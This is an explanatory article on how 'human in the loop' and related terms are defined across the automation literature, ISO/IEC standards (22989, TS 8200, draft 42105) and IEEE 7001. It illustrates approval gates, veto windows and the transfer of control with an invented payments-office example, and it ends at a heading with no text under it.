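# Human in the loop: what ISO, IEEE and other standards bodies have defined, and why the term has no standard meaning

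## The vocabulary and the standards bodies

"Human in the loop" is an informal term for a person taking part in the work of an automated system. Engineers, regulators and sellers of artificial intelligence (AI) use it alongside "human on the loop" and "human out of the loop" to indicate how much say a person has over what the system does. No standards body has fixed the meaning of these phrases for AI across sectors, but several have defined related concepts. Some publish levels of automation, a scale that describes how work is divided between a person and a machine. Others set requirements for human oversight, which means that people monitor an AI system and can intervene in it.

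### What the phrases usually mean

Suppliers might be paid by a company's software. If each payment waits until a clerk approves it, the clerk is in the loop, because the output takes effect only after a person acts. If the software lists the day's payments on a screen and sends each one at five o'clock unless the clerk cancels it, the clerk is on the loop, because the system runs by default while a person watches and can stop or correct it. If the software pays invoices overnight with nobody watching, the human is out of the loop.

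Published definitions often differ from the informal ones. *Beyond Levels of Automation* (Flemisch, Herzberger and colleagues, 2024), a conference paper on how people and machines share control, defines people as in the loop when they are "directly controlling the system" and making decisions in real time. A clerk who only clicks "approve" doesn't fit that definition well. A person on the loop sets goals and limits for the automation and keeps the authority to change them, which sounds more like a finance director than a clerk watching a queue. A person out of the loop may still step in when something exceptional happens, whereas in the informal sense nobody supervises.

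On Arbital, a wiki with many pages on AI safety, *Human in counterfactual loop* gives "in the loop" another meaning, that the system does what a human tells it to. The page also proposes an arrangement that the usual phrases don't cover. Before each action, the system has a very small chance of consulting a person; otherwise it does what it predicts the person would have told it to do. In the payments office, perhaps one invoice in a thousand would reach the clerk.

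*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) gives the broadest of these definitions. It covers people who give feedback, validate output, make decisions or label data. Someone who marked old invoices as genuine or fraudulent during the software's development would count, even if the software now pays every bill without anyone checking.

"On the loop" is no better defined. Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* advises anyone told that a system has meaningful human control "on the loop" to ask what that control consists of in that system. It seems right to ask the same about all of these phrases.

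EU institutions mostly use the term "human oversight" instead. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), which supervises how EU bodies handle personal data, defines human oversight of automated decision-making as the active involvement of at least one human operator who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary. The definition does not require the system to wait for a person, so both the clerk who approves each payment and the clerk who watches the five o'clock queue could satisfy it, provided that they really do evaluate what they see.

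### Where the phrase came from

In control engineering, the loop is a feedback loop. A device repeatedly measures the state of something, compares it with the intended state and corrects the difference. Sometimes a person does the comparing and correcting. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, gives the example of student pilots, who spend much of their training learning to scan the instruments and adjust when the aircraft's actual state differs from the intended one. A pilot doing this is literally a component of the loop. Neither this usage nor the related one in simulation engineering has to do with permission. A human-in-the-loop simulation has a live person at the controls, whereas a purely computational one uses a mathematical model of the operator.

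Automation then took over much of the correcting and left people to supervise. The National Research Council's *Research Needs for Human Factors* (1983) described a growing class of jobs in which people had very high responsibility and very little to do. Bainbridge (1983) pointed to the irony that even highly automated systems, such as electric power networks, need people to supervise, adjust and maintain them. Mitchell and colleagues cite her for what they call the aviation lineage of "human in the loop", in which the person is there to prevent unintended harm. Her argument, however, applies as much to control rooms as to cockpits.

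This research also gave "out of the loop" a meaning that the informal one has lost. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), a study in the journal *Ergonomics*, suggests that intermediate levels of automation might reduce "out-of-the-loop performance problems" by keeping operators involved. The problem is the operator's poor grasp of what is going on. A pilot with full authority over an aircraft on autopilot is on the loop in the informal sense, but can be out of the loop in this one if the autopilot has been flying for hours and the pilot no longer has a clear picture of the aircraft's state.

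The third source was weapons policy, in which the human authorises a consequential act. Arms debates did much to spread the terms. The fourth was machine learning, where the loop is the training cycle. A model makes guesses, people label examples or correct the guesses, and engineers retrain the model on the result. The person shapes the system before it runs, or between versions, and may have no part in any individual decision. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the aviation, weapons and machine-learning lineages have now merged in AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks. One user is supposed to catch errors, authorise actions and, by doing so, generate training data.

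### The ten levels of 1978

Most later attempts at precision build on a scale from underwater robotics. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles, especially their manipulators and sensors. According to the later textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan and Verplank proposed levels of automation to counter the popular notion that a system was either automated or not. They also had a practical reason. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) recounts that they thought neither the devices nor the knowledge existed to build a fully autonomous machine for such work, so they looked for ways to get part of the benefit.

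The original three-page table listed the human's and the computer's functions side by side for each level, with arrows showing which depended on which. The functions were requesting options, getting options, selecting an action, approving it, starting it and telling the human what happened. Later writers condensed the table into ten lines. The table below paraphrases the condensed list, as Cummings reprints it, and the right-hand column shows what each line implies if the person stays silent.

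| Level | What the computer does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts | Nothing happens |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Nothing happens |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Nothing happens |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Nothing happens |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Nothing happens |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | The action goes ahead |
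| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The action goes ahead |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The action goes ahead |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | The action goes ahead |
| 10 | Decides and acts on its own, ignoring the person | The action goes ahead |

Level 5 is an approval gate, where the system waits until a person agrees. Level 6 is a veto window, a period in which a person can stop an action that otherwise goes ahead. The two can look nearly identical on a screen, since both show a proposed payment and a button. But if the clerk is too ill, distracted or overwhelmed to respond, a level 5 system leaves suppliers unpaid, while a level 6 system pays the invoices, including any fraudulent ones.

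The informal phrases are much coarser than the scale. "In the loop" covers levels 1 to 5, from a clerk who does everything by hand to one who accepts a single suggestion. "On the loop" fits level 6, and arguably level 7 if the person can still reverse the action after hearing of it.

The condensed list may mislead readers about how long the human has to intervene at level 6. It gives the human a "restricted time to veto", which a two-second countdown would satisfy. Johnson and colleagues reproduce a fuller description of the level, to which they added a reporting step from level 8. In that version, the computer informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it", so a designer has to ask how long a person needs to understand the proposal and react. Johnson and colleagues also notice that the functions listed for this level do not include one for stopping, although the description plainly needs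 it.

Both mechanisms also appear outside undersea work. Sharkey's *Guideline for the human control of weapons systems* (2018) adapts the supervisory-control research into five levels. At the third, a program selects a target and a human must approve it before the attack; at the fourth, the human has a restricted time to veto. Sharkey prefers the first level, where a human deliberates about the target before initiating any attack. A person can satisfy an approval requirement without thinking about the decision. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue" among users of AI agents, who stop paying close attention to what they approve after repeated requests.

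### What the scale leaves out

Sheridan and Verplank titled their table "Levels of automation in man-computer decision making for a single elemental decisive step". Each level applied to one such step, so Level 10 meant full automation of a single decision, such as whether to pay one invoice. Researchers later applied the levels to whole systems and teams, and Johnson and colleagues quote Sheridan expressing surprise at how seriously people had taken them.

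They also object to the idea of a ranking. At level 3 the computer narrows the options to a few. If the person has no other way to learn what the options are, the computer may have more influence over the outcome than one would expect from its low level. "Autonomy" is also ambiguous, since it can mean the ability to do a task without help or freedom from outside control. A machine at level 6 is semi-autonomous according to the scale, fully autonomous in the first sense if it can do the whole task by itself, and not autonomous at all in the second if a person directs it.

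These objections are strong reasons not to give a whole product one number. They are weaker against the distinction between levels 5 and 6, because one can still ask whether any single action will happen if nobody responds. Cummings defends the scale more narrowly, arguing that it mainly addresses who has the authority to make the final decision and that, although nobody meant it as a rigid design rule, it gave engineers a language for discussing competing designs.

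*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) addressed part of the problem by dividing work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the action. Each stage has its own level of automation, from low to high. The paper offers the model as a basis for choosing which functions to automate and how far, arguing that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it.

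Suppose the payments software collects every invoice and scores it for fraud with no human involvement, then recommends whether to pay, and a clerk must approve before the money moves. Acquisition and analysis are highly automated, and the decision is at level 5. If the bank transfer then runs by itself, the last stage is highly automated too. There is a human in the loop only at the decision stage, and the clerk sees only what the earlier stages pass on. This four-part profile is much more informative than the phrase "human in the loop", but Johnson and colleagues consider it insufficient because sorting activities into types leaves out how the people and machines depend on one another while they work.

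### Who writes the standards

A standard is a document in which a recognised body sets out agreed definitions, rules or guidance for common use. Companies follow standards voluntarily unless a law or contract requires them to.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a federation of national standards bodies, one per country. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) works in much the same way for electrical and electronic technology. A subcommittee of their joint committee on information technology writes their AI standards, which is why those documents carry the prefix ISO/IEC.

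IEEE, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, is a professional association. Individual engineers or companies vote on its standards, whereas countries vote at ISO. At SAE International, formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers, expert committees write documents for road vehicles and aircraft. One of these documents, J3016, is the source of the familiar levels of driving automation.

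CEN and CENELEC are the European counterparts of ISO and IEC. Their national members must adopt each European standard and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it. The European Commission can ask CEN and CENELEC to write a standard to support a particular law. If the Commission then cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard, and a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the legal requirements the standard covers.

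### How a standard is agreed, and what it binds anyone to

At ISO, a project usually starts when a national body or a committee proposes it and enough members of the relevant committee vote to take part. A working group of experts writes a draft and revises it after the committee comments. National bodies then vote on the draft, which passes if at least two thirds of the votes from the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. ISO also requires consensus, which it defines as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important interest. Consensus doesn't require unanimity, but it gives a determined minority leverage over a disputed definition. IEEE requires at least 75% of the voting group to return ballots and at least 75% of those who vote for or against to approve.

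ISO's committees introduce their definitions with the phrase "for the purposes of this document", and the EDPS uses the same words to introduce its definition of human oversight. Another committee is therefore free to define the same term differently. Terminology standards partly remedy this by defining words for other standards to reuse, but each later committee still decides whether to reuse them.

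In ISO and IEC documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. If a standard reads "the system shall hold each payment until an authorised person approves it", a company whose software sends payments automatically does not conform. If the standard used "should" instead, the company could still conform. A definition by itself imposes no requirement, so a committee could define "human in the loop" carefully without requiring anyone to have one.

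Whether a document can contain requirements also depends on its type. An international standard has passed the full vote and may contain requirements. A technical specification may also contain them, but committees publish one when the technology is still developing or when they cannot yet get the agreement a full standard needs. A technical report might survey existing practice or explain concepts, but it contains no requirements, so a company cannot conform to one. IEEE publishes standards, recommended practices and guides, which mainly use "shall", "should" and "may" respectively. SAE publishes J3016 as a recommended practice.

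## ISO and IEC: levels of automation, controllability and human oversight

Three documents from the joint ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI bear on what a person does while a system runs:

- ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2022), which people in the field cite as ISO/IEC 22989, is a terminology standard for AI. It includes a scale of automation.
- ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), or TS 8200, is a technical specification. Controllability is the property of a system that lets a person or another external agent intervene in how it works.
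- ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), or ISO/IEC 42105, is a draft.

Vendors also cite ISO/IEC 42001, but that standard covers how an organisation manages its AI. Of the three documents above, only the draft is specifically about people. The other two allow the supervisor to be another machine, so neither is a good guide to whether a human is in the loop.

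### Automation, autonomy and heteronomy

ISO/IEC 22989 counts a process or system as automated if it "under specified conditions, functions without human intervention". The committee took this definition from a 2015 information technology vocabulary and changed little except to replace "equipment" with "system". Even a thermostat meets it, as does payments software that sends its batch at five o'clock unless a clerk cancels. An AI agent is automated by definition, since the standard describes one as an automated entity that senses its environment, responds to it and acts to achieve its goals. An agent that books travel but stops for approval before paying could still qualify, because it works unaided up to that point and the definition requires independence only under specified conditions.

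Autonomy is much harder to attain. An autonomous system can change its own goal, or the domain it is meant for, without anything external controlling it, overseeing it or intervening. Software that pays every invoice overnight, unsupervised, is not autonomous in this sense, because all it does is pay invoices. It would be autonomous if it could decide, with no outside check, to start lending out the company's spare cash. A driverless taxi that goes where its passengers send it would not meet the definition either. ISO/IEC's definition is closer to freedom from outside control than to the other meaning of autonomy in the previous section, but it also requires that the system be able to change what it is for.

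The opposite of autonomy is heteronomy, from the Greek for "other" and "law". A heteronomous system is one "operating under the constraint of external intervention, control or oversight". The statement of purpose for ISO/IEC TS 8200, however, describes heteronomous systems as a spectrum from no external control to direct control. The overnight payments run could therefore be heteronomous although nobody supervises it, presumably because somebody fixed its task beforehand. This is hard to reconcile with the definition unless "constraint" includes limits that people set before the system starts. If it does, a buyer can learn almost nothing about how a system is supervised from the fact that it is called heteronomous.

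The definitions also differ in that automation is the absence of *human* intervention, whereas autonomy and heteronomy depend on *external* intervention, which need not be human. Suppose a second program watches the payments software and halts it whenever the day's total passes a limit. The payments software is automated because no human intervenes, but it is also heteronomous because the second program constrains it. A reader who saw only the word "heteronomous" could easily assume, wrongly, that a person was involved.

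Standards bodies do not all use "autonomy" this way. In a preview of an aviation vocabulary, BSI (2024), the British standards body, defines autonomy as a characteristic represented by a scale of human oversight and control, so a closely supervised aircraft system still has a place on the scale. Under ISO/IEC 22989, a system is autonomous only if it can change its own goal or domain without outside control. That definition has no scale and does not use the word "human".

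### The levels in clause 5.13

The ISO/IEC 22989 scale is in a clause titled "Autonomy, heteronomy and automation". *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024), a catalogue written partly for people who draft AI standards, lists six levels from that scale. The table paraphrases the list, and the right-hand column applies each level to the payments office only as an illustration.

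| Level | Criterion | In the payments office |
|---|---|---|
| No automation | The operator has full control of the system | The clerk types in every payment |
| Assistance | The system assists an operator | The software fills in the supplier's bank details |
| Partial automation | Some sub-functions are fully automated, but an external agent remains in control of the system | The software matches invoices to orders by itself; the clerk decides what to pay |
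| Conditional automation | The system sustains a specific performance while an external agent stands ready to take over | The software pays invoices all day; the clerk is on call for problems |
| High automation | The system does parts of its mission without external intervention | The software handles domestic invoices from start to finish, but not foreign ones |
| Full automation | The system can do its entire mission without external intervention | The software can handle every invoice from start to finish |

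Autonomy is outside these six levels and, going by the definitions, would lie beyond full automation. A fully automated system can complete its whole mission alone, whereas an autonomous one can also change the mission. In marketing, a supplier may call a product "fully autonomous" to mean that it needs no help with a fixed task, but in ISO/IEC's terms that product is fully automated rather than autonomous.

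"Assistance" is the vaguest of the six. It covers filling in bank details and, it seems, telling the clerk which of two hundred invoices to pay. Levels 2 to 4 of the 1978 scale could all count as assistance, although a clerk who sees one recommendation is in a very different position from one who sees the whole list.

The choice between the two highest levels depends on how the mission is defined. Software that pays domestic invoices but not foreign ones performs part of its mission if the mission is "pay the company's invoices". If the vendor defines the mission as "pay domestic invoices", the same software performs all of it and moves up to full automation. Partial and high automation are also hard to tell apart, because the list gives no rule for distinguishing a fully automated sub-function from a part of the mission. It helps to ask whether an external agent controls the whole, but an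 agent might control half of the work closely and ignore the rest. A contract that uses the levels should therefore define the mission first.

The levels are also poor at distinguishing an approval gate from a veto window. Suppose software can handle every invoice alone, but the finance director has set it to wait for the clerk's approval each time. The software meets the criterion for full automation, which is about what the system *can* do. It also seems to meet the criterion for partial automation, since the clerk controls what leaves the bank. An assessor would probably choose partial automation when rating the system as configured, but could choose full automation when rating the product as sold. If the director then turns the setting off, the clerk goes from approving every payment to approving none, yet the level assigned to the product as sold stays the same.

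A veto window is also hard to place. Conditional automation requires a person who is ready to take over the work, and a clerk who can only cancel a payment can't do that. The window could count as high or full automation, since the payment goes through if the clerk does nothing. The 1978 scale is more useful here because it has separate levels for approval and veto.

### Why "external agent" matters

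The criteria for partial and conditional automation mention an external agent where an ordinary reader might expect a person. Gipiškis and colleagues take this seriously. They separate the degree of supervision, for which they use the ISO/IEC levels, from the kind of supervisor, and they list three kinds:

- one or more humans
- weaker but reliable AI systems with little or no autonomy, perhaps with occasional human review
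- rule-based programs, such as the filters already used in generative AI products

In their view, the level does not depend on which of these does the supervising. Conditional automation, for example, requires something ready to take over. If the payments clerk retires and the company installs a backup program that takes over when the main software fails, the system can remain at the same level even though the arrangement no longer includes a person.

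The scale measures how independent the machine is of anything outside it, not how much control people have. The difference may seem unimportant at the bottom of the scale, where the operator will usually be a person. It becomes important in the middle, where a buyer might read "conditional automation" as a promise that staff are standing by.

The wider term suits a general vocabulary because some interventions have to happen faster than people can act. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026), a paper on AI in critical infrastructure, gives the example of balancing the load on an electricity grid within milliseconds. A human supervisor would be too slow to help, but an independent safety controller might be very effective. A vocabulary that recognised only human control could not distinguish a grid with such a controller from a grid with no safeguards.

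But under the wider term, it can be unclear what counts as external. Suppose the supplier sells the payments software with a fraud filter that can block a transfer. If the filter is part of the system, blocking a transfer is one of the system's own functions. If the filter is a separate system, it is an external agent and the payments software is under its control, even though the code is identical in both cases. The case of a human clerk is clearer, because few people would describe the clerk as a component of the product.

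A system can also have different levels of automation relative to different supervisors. Gipiškis and colleagues describe a system that works with assistance from a rule-based program, while a human takes over only if the system reaches a failure state. They call this conditional automation with respect to the human. A statement such as "the system is at the conditional level" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the external agent.

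Writers sometimes use "external" and "human" interchangeably. Gipiškis and colleagues, for example, present the ISO/IEC definition of autonomy as one based on the absence of human oversight, but the definition they quote uses the word "external". They prefer to base their own levels of autonomy on capabilities, such as whether the system learns during operation or can modify and copy itself. Their highest level is an "autopoietic" system, which can modify or copy itself without human aid. A system that copied itself without ever changing its goal would be at the top of their scale but would not obviously be autonomous under the ISO/IEC definition.

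### Whether ISO/IEC 22989 defines the human role

Neither "human in the loop" nor "human oversight" appears in ISO/IEC 22989's clause titles or among the 35 terms it defines under the heading "Terms related to AI". A definition of oversight could still appear among the standard's separate terms on trustworthiness, where it would fit best. Readers can check those terms themselves, since the AI Standards Hub, a British site that tracks AI standards, lists ISO/IEC 22989 as free to access.

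Gipiškis and colleagues had the ISO/IEC levels available but take their definitions of the loop phrases from elsewhere. They say a human in the loop influences most or all of the system's decisions throughout its operation. A human on the loop supervises but usually need not step in for the system to keep working, and a human out of the loop rarely or never supervises or intervenes. They put all three under a heading for supervision by "one or more humans (human-in-the-loop)", which, read literally, makes a human out of the loop a kind of human in the loop.

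ISO/IEC 22989 uses the term "human-machine teaming" for people and machines working together. *Autonomy*, a page in the technology classification scheme of Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, quotes the standard's definition as the "integration of human interaction with machine intelligence capabilities". This is broad enough to cover both a clerk who approves each payment and a clerk who occasionally asks a chatbot about an invoice. It doesn't specify who decides, or whether the machine waits for a person before acting.

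ORNL evidently needed something more specific, because it built six levels of its own:

- manual
- machine-assisted
- human as primary
- machine as primary
- human supervisor
- machine only

The ORNL scheme is closer to the informal vocabulary than anything in the ISO/IEC list, since "human supervisor" at least names a human role. It also uses "autonomy" for the level of human-machine teaming rather than a system's ability to change its goals. Very simple programs can be classified differently under the two schemes. ORNL's manual level is the execution of a script whose outcome the human operator fully knows and controls. If that script runs to completion without intervention, it would seem to be automated by the ISO/IEC definition. This is because ORNL classifies the script by who determines the outcome, while ISO/IEC classifies it by whether anyone has to intervene while it runs.

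The 2022 text is still in its first edition, but ISO/IEC is developing two amendments. The first adds terms relating to generative AI, according to a summary of the draft by the German standards body DIN. The enquiry on the European version, a twelve-page draft, closed on 17 November 2025, and its catalogue entry lists a publication date of March 2027. Many current arguments about human approval concern generative AI, so this amendment could conceivably add a definition of "human in the loop", though DIN mentions none in its summary. Work on the second amendment began in October 2025, and DIN's entry for it lists no subject.

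CEN and CENELEC approved ISO/IEC 22989 as a European standard in June 2023 without modification, and their national members had until the end of that year to adopt it. The same vocabulary, including its references to external agents, is therefore the national standard in more than thirty countries. Slovenia's new edition, published in July 2026, still uses the 2022 text as corrected in December 2025.

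### Controllability in ISO/IEC TS 8200

A scale of automation gives a rough idea of how far a machine works alone, but it doesn't explain how anyone would stop the machine or take over from it. ISO/IEC TS 8200 covers that subject. The AI Standards Hub dates the project from August 2021. ISO and IEC put the final draft to a vote between 26 December 2023 and 20 February 2024, and published the 34-page document in April 2024.

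The statement of purpose for ISO/IEC TS 8200 bases the need for control on an engineering concern, that AI systems can be unpredictable. Some AI techniques, such as deep neural networks, lack a full explanation of how they reach their outputs, which makes a system's behaviour uncertain and can create hazards for its users. The statement therefore calls for designers to make the system observable and to build in ways for someone or something else to take control. In the weapons debates and much of the law on automated decisions, the case for human involvement rests on responsibility or dignity, and would hold even if the machine were perfectly predictable.

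The specification covers four areas:

- observing the system's state and changing it
- the process and cost of transferring control
- how to react to uncertainty during a transfer
- how to check that the controls work

A state is the condition the system is in at a given moment, such as running, paused or waiting for approval. ISO/IEC breaks a change of state into a target, criteria, a process, effects and side effects. For the payments software, the target might be the paused state, and the criteria might be that the batch contains more than ten invoices with new bank details. The process is whatever the software does to stop cleanly. One effect is that no more money leaves the account, and a side effect is that honest suppliers wait longer to be paid.

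The specification also has a section on closed-loop and open-loop systems. These terms refer to the feedback loop of control engineering, which a thermostat has and a basic toaster lacks. A closed-loop system can run for years without a person in it, so the term "closed loop" in a product description doesn't show that a human is involved.

According to the specification's purpose statement, an intervention calls for a transfer of control between the AI system and "a human or another external agent". Designers should identify in advance the points where a transfer must be possible. The transfer should be easy to carry out, within reasonable limits of time, space, energy and complexity, and should interrupt both sides as little as possible. The statement treats these factors as determining how effective the control is. As an engineering matter, that seems right to me only in the sense that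 a stop button that takes ten minutes to work can't protect against something that happens in five.

### One handover, step by step

This example of a transfer in the payments office and its numbers are invented, but the steps follow the areas that the specification covers. The software sends one payment every five seconds, and the day's batch has 400 payments.

1. Before the software goes live, its designers decide where control can change hands. They allow a handover between payments but not in the middle of one, because a half-finished transfer is hard to reverse or even to account for.
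2. When the software has sent 212 payments, it detects that 30 of the remaining 188 invoices carry new bank details, which can be a sign of fraud. The clerk's screen shows how many payments have gone, how many remain and which ones look wrong.
3. Thirty is above the limit of ten that the designers set. The software completes the current payment, starts no others and sends the clerk an alert. It has now disengaged from the task, but nobody has taken over.
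4. The clerk is at lunch and sees the alert after twelve minutes. The clerk confirms the takeover, and only then does the screen show a person in control.
5. The clerk telephones the suppliers concerned, cancels the 30 suspicious payments and releases the other 158 by hand.
6. The clerk hands control back. Before it resumes, the software compares its own list with the bank's, so that it doesn't pay the 158 suppliers again.

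The gap between steps 3 and 4 is the most dangerous part. The designers made the software stop while it waited, so the clerk's lunch caused a twelve-minute delay. If they had let the software continue until the clerk took over, it would have sent another 144 payments in that time, even with the same clerk, alert and authority to intervene. Those payments might have included all 30 suspicious ones.

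However, stopping may sometimes do more harm than carrying on, for example when a vehicle stops in a motorway lane or a pump stops in a flooded mine. Designers of such systems need a third state that is safe to stay in until someone confirms they have control, such as being parked at the side of the road.

Uncertainty can exist on both sides of a transfer. In the payments office, an opened alert doesn't show that the clerk has understood it, so step 4 requires a confirmation. The clerk, in turn, may not know whether a payment marked "pending" has left the bank. If the screen shows the wrong status, the clerk could pay someone twice or wrongly assume that a fraudulent payment is still in the queue. Better records would help, but they would make the handover more complex and perhaps slower, and the specification tells designers to limit both complexity and time.

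Finally, all this needs testing. The company might run the batch with fake invoices and measure how long the clerk takes, then repeat the test with the clerk absent or the bank's connection down. Testing only whether the button works would miss most of the problems that occurred at lunchtime.

Replacing the clerk with a fraud-checking program would make the handover easier by nearly every measure. The program would not take breaks and could take over in well under a second. Since TS 8200 accepts an external agent of any kind, a company that cared only about ease of handover would have a reason to remove the person. But the program might not judge a strange invoice as well as the clerk, and the company might want a human to be responsible for the decision.

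Sharma and Pursiainen nevertheless find the specification useful for thinking about human control. They say it emphasises observability, transfer of control, reaction to uncertainty and verification, and they discuss the loop phrases alongside it. In their interpretation, control must pass to a human in the loop before a high-consequence action, whereas a human on the loop gets control only by interrupting the system or taking over. This is a clear statement of the informal distinction, but it comes from Sharma and Pursiainen rather than ISO/IEC.

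They add a fourth arrangement, "human in command", in which people set the goals, safety limits and escalation rules, and the AI works within them. This resembles the heteronomous system that nobody controls while it runs. They also conclude that more autonomy is acceptable in critical infrastructure only if people can monitor the system, interrupt it and take control in time, and keep authority over high-consequence decisions. The need to monitor, interrupt and take control follows fairly naturally from a framework about controllability, but they add the requirement that humans keep authority.

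Controllability is also only a property of the machine. The payments software could be fully controllable, with an excellent display and a reliable handover, and the company could still run it every night with the office empty and no human in the loop. Human oversight requires people who use the controls, and ISO and IEC started a separate project on human oversight.

### The draft guidance on human oversight

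According to DIN, work on ISO/IEC 42105 began on 21 August 2023, about a year after the vocabulary appeared and while TS 8200 was still in preparation. According to the scope published by the Serbian standards body, the draft gives guidance on "human oversight", its term for human control and monitoring of AI systems. It extends TS 8200 and applies to all types of organisations.

The important change is the word "human". Under TS 8200, either the clerk or the fraud-checking program could be the agent that takes over. Under the scope of 42105, a program that monitors another program isn't human oversight, though a clerk might well use one as a tool. The wording also joins control and monitoring. A clerk who watches the payments screen but can't stop a payment is monitoring without control, while one who only has a stop button in a locked cupboard has control of a sort but isn't monitoring.

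The scope is less specific than the EDPS definition in the previous section, which also calls for the human operator to evaluate the system's decisions. An operator can monitor a payments system by checking that it is running and that the queue is moving, without considering whether any particular invoice is genuine. The scope is only a summary, though, and the guidance itself may well cover evaluation. The scope also fits both an approval gate and a veto window, since both involve human control and could involve monitoring.

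The title describes the document as guidance, so the finished version will probably recommend practices instead of imposing requirements, which would leave a company little to conform to. The ISO/IEC project may differ in this respect from EN 18229-3, the separate European draft on human oversight.

The subcommittee's terms may not yet be unified partly because separate working groups handle vocabulary and human oversight. DIN assigns the amendments of ISO/IEC 22989, the shared vocabulary, to Working Group 1, which handles foundational standards. Working Group 3, on trustworthiness, prepared TS 8200 and is responsible for ISO/IEC 42105. Adding Working Group 3's terms to the shared vocabulary would need an amendment or a new edition of 22989.

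The draft of 42105 reached the enquiry stage, when national bodies vote and comment, on 24 November 2025. BSI released it for public comment in Britain the same day, and DIN gave 16 February 2026 as the end of the enquiry in Germany. The Serbian catalogue still shows the project at the enquiry stage, DIN still lists it as a draft, and neither gives a publication date. The catalogues give the scope and dates but not the draft's definitions, which may change in response to national bodies' comments before ISO and IEC publish a final text.

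## IEEE: what its AI standards say about human involvement

IEEE lists more than a hundred standards and projects on AI and related technology. Going by their titles and summaries, none defines "human in the loop" or grades how much a person takes part in what a system does. Some IEEE documents deal with similar enough subjects to cause confusion. IEEE 7001 has numbered levels, but they grade transparency. IEEE 3152 distinguishes people, machines and mixtures of the two, but only so that others know which they are dealing with. A white paper on defence systems, which is not a standard, directly addresses human decisions.

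Some of the standards may contain relevant definitions that their summaries, which are only a sentence or two long, leave out. The most likely are IEEE 1872 and 1872.2, which are ontologies for robotics. An ontology sets out the concepts in a field and how they relate, and it would be hard to describe autonomous robots fully without describing their operators. IEEE 2755, a guide to terms for "intelligent process automation", covers software much like the payments program in the earlier examples. Its companion, IEEE 2755.1, classifies product features so that buyers can rely on manufacturers' claims. Its summary mentions how sophisticated each feature is, but not who approves the payments.

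### Levels of transparency

IEEE describes the purpose of IEEE 7001 as setting measurable, testable levels of transparency for autonomous systems. Because it sets levels, it is the easiest of these documents to mistake for a scale of automation. Its principle is that people should always be able to find out how and why a system behaved as it did. IEEE authorised the project in December 2016, published the standard in March 2022 and offers it free of charge.

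Winfield and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, describe the draft. It defines transparency as a transfer of information from a system or its designers to a stakeholder. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of what the system did, and in a form that means something to that stakeholder. The draft has five groups of stakeholders:

- users
- the general public and bystanders
- safety certification agencies
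- accident investigators
- lawyers and expert witnesses

Each group has its own scale from 0 to 5, because a manual that satisfies a user would be little help to a crash investigator. The published standard still has five levels for each group, according to IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*. The table below paraphrases the draft's levels for accident investigators, using Winfield and colleagues' shortened version for robots. The right-hand column is only an illustration.

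| Level | What investigators get | In the payments office |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | No record of the day's payments |
| 1 | A recording of the situation before and during the accident | A video of the payments screen |
| 2 | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's actions | A log of invoices received, buttons the clerk pressed and payments sent |
| 3 | The same log in an open or industry format, with high-level decisions added | The log also shows which invoices the software chose to pay |
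| 4 | The reasons for those decisions as well | The log also shows why it chose them |
| 5 | Tools for visualising the log as well | The investigator can replay the day on a chart |

A program that pays every invoice overnight with nobody watching would reach level 5, the highest on this scale, if it logged each decision with its reasons and came with a good viewer for the logs. A program that waits for a clerk to approve every payment but keeps no records would stay at level 0, the lowest, even though it has a human in the loop.

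The two are connected because a level 2 log includes user commands. An investigator might find in the log that the clerk approved 200 invoices in four minutes, which would be good evidence that the approvals meant little. But level 2 requires only that the system record the commands it receives, not that anyone give them.

The levels for users are closer to what the clerk needs. Level 1 is a manual, and level 2 presents it as an interactive visualisation or simulation. At level 3, the robot can answer the question "why did you just do that?", and at level 4 it can answer "what would you do if...?" The draft left the fifth level undefined. A clerk who could ask why the software proposed paying a strange invoice would probably make better decisions, but the explanation could also lead to worse ones. Winfield and colleagues cite research in which explanations made people overconfident in a model,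 and they warn that transparency may contribute to automation bias, the tendency to trust automated systems too much.

The main worked example is RoboTED, a fictional teddy bear with a chatbot inside. It reaches level 1 or 2 for all five groups of stakeholders. Its makers supply a manual and a visual guide, the bear announces that it is a robot, and it has a safety certificate, a data log and an ethical risk assessment, but no adult has to approve anything it tells the child.

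Under the draft, a system complies if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so a user manual could be enough. Winfield and colleagues consider it misleading to say only that a system "is compliant with P7001", and want assessors to report the level for each group instead. Compliance alone doesn't show that anyone supervises the system.

The draft defines an autonomous system as one that can make decisions itself, "with a varying degree of human intervention depending on the system's level of autonomy". It then defines levels of transparency rather than levels of human involvement. Its definition of an autonomous system also conflicts with ISO/IEC 22989, which reserves "autonomous" for systems that can change their own goal or domain. Payments software that decides which invoices to pay would be autonomous under the IEEE draft but only automated under the ISO/IEC vocabulary.

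### Marks for people and machines

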